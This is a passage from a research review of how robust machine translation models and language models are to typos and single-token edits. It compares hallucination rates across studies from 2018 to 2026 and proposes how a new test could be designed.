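Each sentence that passed the quality filter received three edits. One put a punctuation mark or one of the 50 most frequent tokens at the start. Another introduced misspellings by changing each character with a probability of 1 per cent. The third capitalised words with a probability of 10 per cent and always changed at least one. Guerreiro and colleagues mention no such minimum for the misspellings, so that edit may have left some sentences unchanged. The chance of this is 37 per cent for a 100-character sentence.

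The filter kept the best-translated fifth of the test set's 2,009 sentences, which gives 402 sentences and 1,206 edits for each language. The published rates fit a total of 1,206 edits, since a median of 0.08 per cent is one failure in 1,206 and every average rate works out to a whole number of failures. The table gives these reconstructed counts for the first version of the study, which did not yet include GPT-4 or the speech transcripts. "Low-resource" languages are those with little training text.

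| Model | 7 low-resource languages (8,442 edits) | 19 medium-resource languages (22,914 edits) | 5 high-resource languages (6,030 edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 18 (0.213%) | 2 (0.009%) | 1 (0.017%) |
| M2M, 418 million | 22 (0.261%) | 32 (0.140%) | 0 |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 7 (0.083%) | 8 (0.035%) | 0 |
| M2M, 12 billion | 25 (0.296%) | 4 (0.017%) | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 5 (0.059%) | 42 (0.183%) | 0 |

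None of the M2M models failed in the five high-resource languages (German, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian), and neither did ChatGPT. If a model does not fail on any of n independent edits, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. With 1,206 edits per language, that limit is 0.25 per cent for a single language and 0.05 per cent, or one edit in 2,000, for all five pooled. The real limits are somewhat higher, because each sentence appears three times per language and many sentences probably recur across languages. These tests could easily have missed a rate like the one in 17,500 that Shi and colleagues found for unrelated output after a deleted character.

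The largest model sometimes failed more often than a smaller one. In the low-resource languages, the 12-billion-parameter M2M failed 25 times and the 1.2-billion-parameter version 7 times. Three of the seven languages account for 24 of the largest model's 25 failures. It had none in three others, and its median of 0.08 per cent means that it had exactly one in the remaining language. In Asturian, both the largest M2M and SMaLL100 did much worse than the smallest M2M. In the medium-resource languages, where the sample is larger, failures fell as model size increased, from 32 to 8 to 4.

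SMaLL100 was the smallest model but failed less often than the model it was trained to imitate, with 21 failures against 29. It learned from the same number of sentence pairs for each translation direction, so common languages did not dominate its training. It also has three decoder layers instead of twelve. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder, and ALTI+ measured a higher source contribution in SMaLL100 than in the M2M models. Since the training data and the architecture both changed, it is unclear which change helped.

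In the first version of the study, too, the quality of the original translation barely predicted whether an edit would make a model fail. The correlations for the four dedicated translation models ranged from −0.05 to −0.02.

In low-resource languages, typing mistakes are a minor problem compared with the hallucinations that models produce on unedited sentences. Without any edits, the three M2M models hallucinated in an average of 11 to 15 per cent of translations to or from these languages, though the medians were between 1 and 3 per cent. The perturbation test gave much lower rates, partly because of its quality filter.

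Larger models produced fewer natural hallucinations, but when a model produced a detached hallucination, retranslating the sentence with another M2M model often did not fix it. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared training data. Some of the toxic hallucinations matched reference translations in that data word for word.

### Have the rates fallen since 2018?

The hallucination rates of 73 per cent in 2018 and about 0.1 per cent in 2023 are not directly comparable. The older figure is the share of sentences that failed after at least one of many insertions, while the newer figures are shares of single edits that caused a failure. With 300 edits to each sentence instead of three, a rate of 0.296 per cent per edit could have produced failures in up to 59 per cent of sentences.

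The failure rate per edit hardly changed. Over all 31 languages, the models in the table failed after 0.04 to 0.14 per cent of edits. Raunak and colleagues had found a rate of 0.09 per cent for random sentences in 2021, and Shi and colleagues found severe errors after 0.007 to 0.32 per cent of deletions in 2022. The newer models had similar rates in many more languages, some of them with little training text. But their test was easier because it used only the sentences they translated best.

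The 2018 models translated from German, a high-resource language, into English, so the 2023 results for high-resource languages allow a closer comparison. Assuming 300 insertions per sentence, the 2018 recurrent model with beam search must have failed after at least 0.22 per cent of insertions. A third of the 2023 edits were insertions, or 2,010 across the five high-resource languages. The M2M models had no failures after these insertions. At the 2018 rate, each model should have had four or five, and the chance of it having none would have been about 1 per cent.

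But if Lee and colleagues tried every token in all four positions, the minimum rate for 2018 falls to 0.055 per cent. The expected number of failures would then be one, so finding none would not be surprising. The 2023 test also inserted only punctuation and frequent tokens, and it translated out of English. The newer models are probably safer in well-resourced languages, but these counts are not enough to show it.

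### How ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed

ChatGPT failed more often in medium-resource languages than in low-resource ones, the opposite of the general pattern for dedicated translation models. It also failed in different ways, often answering in the wrong language, adding text or declining to translate, but never getting stuck repeating itself.

Guerreiro and colleagues misspelled two words in a sentence about sharks, writing "humams" and "Mosb", and asked ChatGPT to translate it into Lithuanian. ChatGPT instead wrote out the translation instruction in Lithuanian and then repeated the English sentence. The repeated text had "humans" and "Most", so the model had recognized the misspelled words. The same thing happened with a Czech translation of a sentence containing "eatly", "beind" and "landnng". ChatGPT failed to translate these sentences at all, whereas a conventional model might have produced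 a translation unrelated to their meaning.

ChatGPT also produced hallucinations of the older kind. After the researchers put "or" in front of a sentence about people speaking Italian at work and using Latin in religious ceremonies, it wrote in Croatian about mysterious figures hiding behind the Spartacist Alliance. Detectors for natural hallucinations catch more than 85 per cent of induced ones, but this finding presumably applies more to the dedicated translation models than to ChatGPT, because the detector ALTI+ needs access to a model's internal calculations.

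Almost all of these failures disappeared on resampling, so chance may have caused many of them. The 47 failures in the table are therefore best read as an upper limit on the number that the edits caused.

Guerreiro and colleagues report that GPT-4 had fewer failures in low-resource languages than any other model, and that these were spread over fewer languages. They also ran the test on sentences from a 2022 translation competition, published after the models' training data cut-off. This makes it less likely that the models had already seen the sentences, though Guerreiro and colleagues could not rule it out. GPT-4 had no failures on these sentences, while ChatGPT still sometimes replied that it could not translate English into Russian.

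### Misspellings in general

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared older and newer models on misspelled text. They misspelled between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in each source sentence by swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping or doubling a letter, or replacing one with a neighbour on the keyboard. They tested translation in both directions between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese.

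The researchers scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with both the source and a reference. Unlike BLEU, it gives credit for synonyms. For each model and type of mistake, they fitted a straight line to the drop in COMET score against the share of damaged words. The slope is the number of points the model would lose if every word were misspelled.

The table gives the results for English to French. OPUS is a conventional Transformer for one language pair, NLLB is a multilingual Transformer, and Tower is a language model trained further for translation.

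| Model | Parameters | Score on clean text | Letters swapped | Letter dropped | Letter doubled | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Unknown | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The models score almost equally on clean text. Judging by the slopes, swapping letters in one word out of ten would lower OPUS's score by about 7 points and GPT-3.5's by less than half a point. OPUS lost the most in all eight translation directions and with all four kinds of mistake.

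These are average scores, so they don't count hallucinations and show little about how the translations fail. Peters and Martins measured fluency with a separate language model and found that output from NLLB and GPT-3.5 stayed fluent as the damage increased. NLLB's translation quality fell at the same time, so a reader without access to the source would have had little warning of the decline.

### What explains the gain?

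Size and training on many languages do not fully explain why OPUS did badly, although it was the smallest model and the only one limited to a single language pair. Peters and Martins tested these explanations by adding other multilingual models to the experiment with swapped letters. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters did nearly as well as the larger one, but M2M, which is also multilingual and has 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS. Something else must therefore matter, but Peters and Martins do not identify it. None of the open models was trained specifically for robustness.

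The same M2M model hallucinated only 15 times after 37,386 edits in the 2023 test, so a model can evidently be fragile on heavily misspelled text and still rarely hallucinate after one or two mistakes. OPUS might therefore also do well on the perturbation test, and the large gain in average quality need not mean an equally large fall in hallucinations.

Tokenization may account for part of the difference. When every English word contained a mistyped key, the OPUS tokenizer went from 1.25 tokens per word to 2.71, while NLLB's went from 1.40 to 2.20. In Korean, Tower already splits clean text into very short tokens, so a misspelling changes fewer of them. After letter swaps, the overlap between the original and altered tokens was almost twice as high for Tower as for NLLB. Yet Tower lost slightly more quality than NLLB when translating those sentences into English, so keeping the tokens similar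 is not enough to preserve translation quality.

Peters and Martins also tested spelling correction before translation. A large neural corrector recovered more than 40 points for OPUS when at least half of the English words were misspelled. It helped NLLB and Tower less, and made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse. GPT-3.5 was presumably already correcting most of the mistakes.

### Real social media text

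Artificial mistakes might have exaggerated the gain, so Peters and Martins also tested the models on Reddit posts with professional translations. On these posts, GPT-3.5 led OPUS by 3.8 points from English to French and 4.7 points from French to English, compared with 1.1 and 0.2 points on clean Wikipedia text. Only about 2 per cent of the English words in the posts are misspelled, so much of the difference may come from slang and unfamiliar subjects.

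Tweets with manually corrected versions gave a cleaner comparison, because each model could translate the same message with and without its mistakes. The tweets have no reference translations, so quality was estimated automatically. On this estimate, when translating from English to German, OPUS lost 6.5 points on the original tweets compared with the corrected ones, NLLB 2.7, Tower 1.7 and GPT-3.5 1.2. The order was the same for English to Spanish, German to English and Spanish to English.

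Correcting Reddit posts before translation did not help. With Tower as the translator, the neural corrector improved 29 per cent of the translations and worsened 35 per cent, probably because it changed unusual words that were not mistakes.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

In the most relevant recent experiment, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open language models on translation and several other tasks. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers' program imitates real typing mistakes by using each language's keyboard layout, placing more mistakes in long words and swapping only letters typed with different hands. In an initial check of seven languages, human judges found its mistakes more natural than random ones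 in six.

A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters had an average translation score of 35.4 when 10 per cent of the words contained typing mistakes and 29.7 when 70 per cent did. Random mistakes in 70 per cent of the words lowered the score further, to 24.2. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the training text of such models contains many natural mistakes. If so, tests that use random edits may overstate the harm caused by ordinary typing mistakes.

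Larger models usually lost less of their score when the text contained mistakes. With mistakes in 10 per cent of the words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its score, averaged over all tasks, and the largest lost 3.7 per cent. But the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 per cent. Further training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust to mistakes.

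The Gemma models handled source errors better when translating from English than when translating into it. Peters and Martins found the same for Tower, which lost 19 points from English to German and 29 points from German to English when every word contained a letter swap. Language models learn mostly from English text, which may be why they are best at repairing English words. OPUS, which was trained only on sentences paired with their translations, showed the opposite pattern between English and German.

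*Lius* (2026), which presents a translation model for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia, gives a few examples of how individual edits to the source affect the translation. When "kemudian" ("then") was missing its first letter, the model still produced a suitable phrase. When whole words were deleted, it sometimes added content unrelated to the source. The paper gives no failure rates for these examples, but they agree with the older finding that missing words cause unrelated output more often than missing letters.

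### Failures without any edit

Prompted models also produce the kinds of failure seen in ChatGPT even when the source sentence is unedited. For *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) had 12 language models translate 66,000 unedited sentences and used simple rules to flag added explanations and output in the wrong language. The rates depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained only the source sentence and the names of the two languages, the rules flagged 97 per cent of outputs from Gemma 3 27B and 61 per cent from DeepSeek-V3.2. An instruction to output only the translation lowered both rates to about 3 per cent.

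Most of these outputs probably contained a good translation with something added, so they are not hallucinations in the older sense. But an estimated 12 per cent of the noise consisted of replies unrelated to the source, such as the model introducing itself as an AI assistant. The remaining 3 per cent may be partly false alarms, since several very different models had almost the same rate.

Some of these failures seem to happen because the model never starts translating. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 sometimes answered the source sentence, elaborated on its topic or continued it. Strengthening a single internal feature made it translate instead. If small edits to the source weaken that feature, that would explain why ChatGPT could read a misspelled sentence correctly and still not translate it. Nobody appears to have tested whether they do.

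Other failures are harder to spot. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), language models add fluent text that is only partly or minimally detached from the source. The perturbation test would miss most of these additions because a translation with an invented clause still shares many words with the reference.

A low hallucination rate may also reflect an easy test. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* describes an October 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers found that many models almost never hallucinate on existing benchmarks but often do on harder material. Qian and Scherrer's *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) compared 15 models and found the familiar pattern of lower quality for low-resource languages and for pairs that don't include English.

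### Can current models read damaged text?

Work on other tasks suggests that recent language models repair damaged words well, but not perfectly. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) took school mathematics and programming contest problems and inserted an invisible character after every letter, space and punctuation mark, so that "the" became six tokens. DeepSeek's reasoning model still solved 88.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, against 94.4 per cent of the clean ones. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 95.6 to 57.5 per cent.

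When Qwen wrote out a cleaned-up version of a problem before solving it, it produced whole words rather than copying letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first recovers the meaning inside its layers. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, asking Qwen to remove the noise raised its accuracy from 43 to 66 per cent, so it could correct more of the noise than it did unprompted.

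Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that stronger models remain sensitive to small edits on multiple-choice questions. They tried several changes to individual words, including typos, extra spaces and split or merged words, and recorded the most harmful one for each of six benchmarks. On average, that change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points, about as much as it lowered the scores of much smaller open models. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by roughly 2 per cent on a widely used test of general knowledge. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in its normal mode. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is also a much smaller failure than a translation unrelated to the source sentence.

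Researchers would need to change the single-token test before rerunning it on a current language model. The prompt should ask for the translation only, because otherwise explanations would account for many of the failures. Researchers would also have to translate each unedited sentence as many times as they translate its edited versions, to find out how often the model fails by chance. The test would have to be large, because ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 edits without a failure, nearly as many as each model received in 2023 across all 31 languages.
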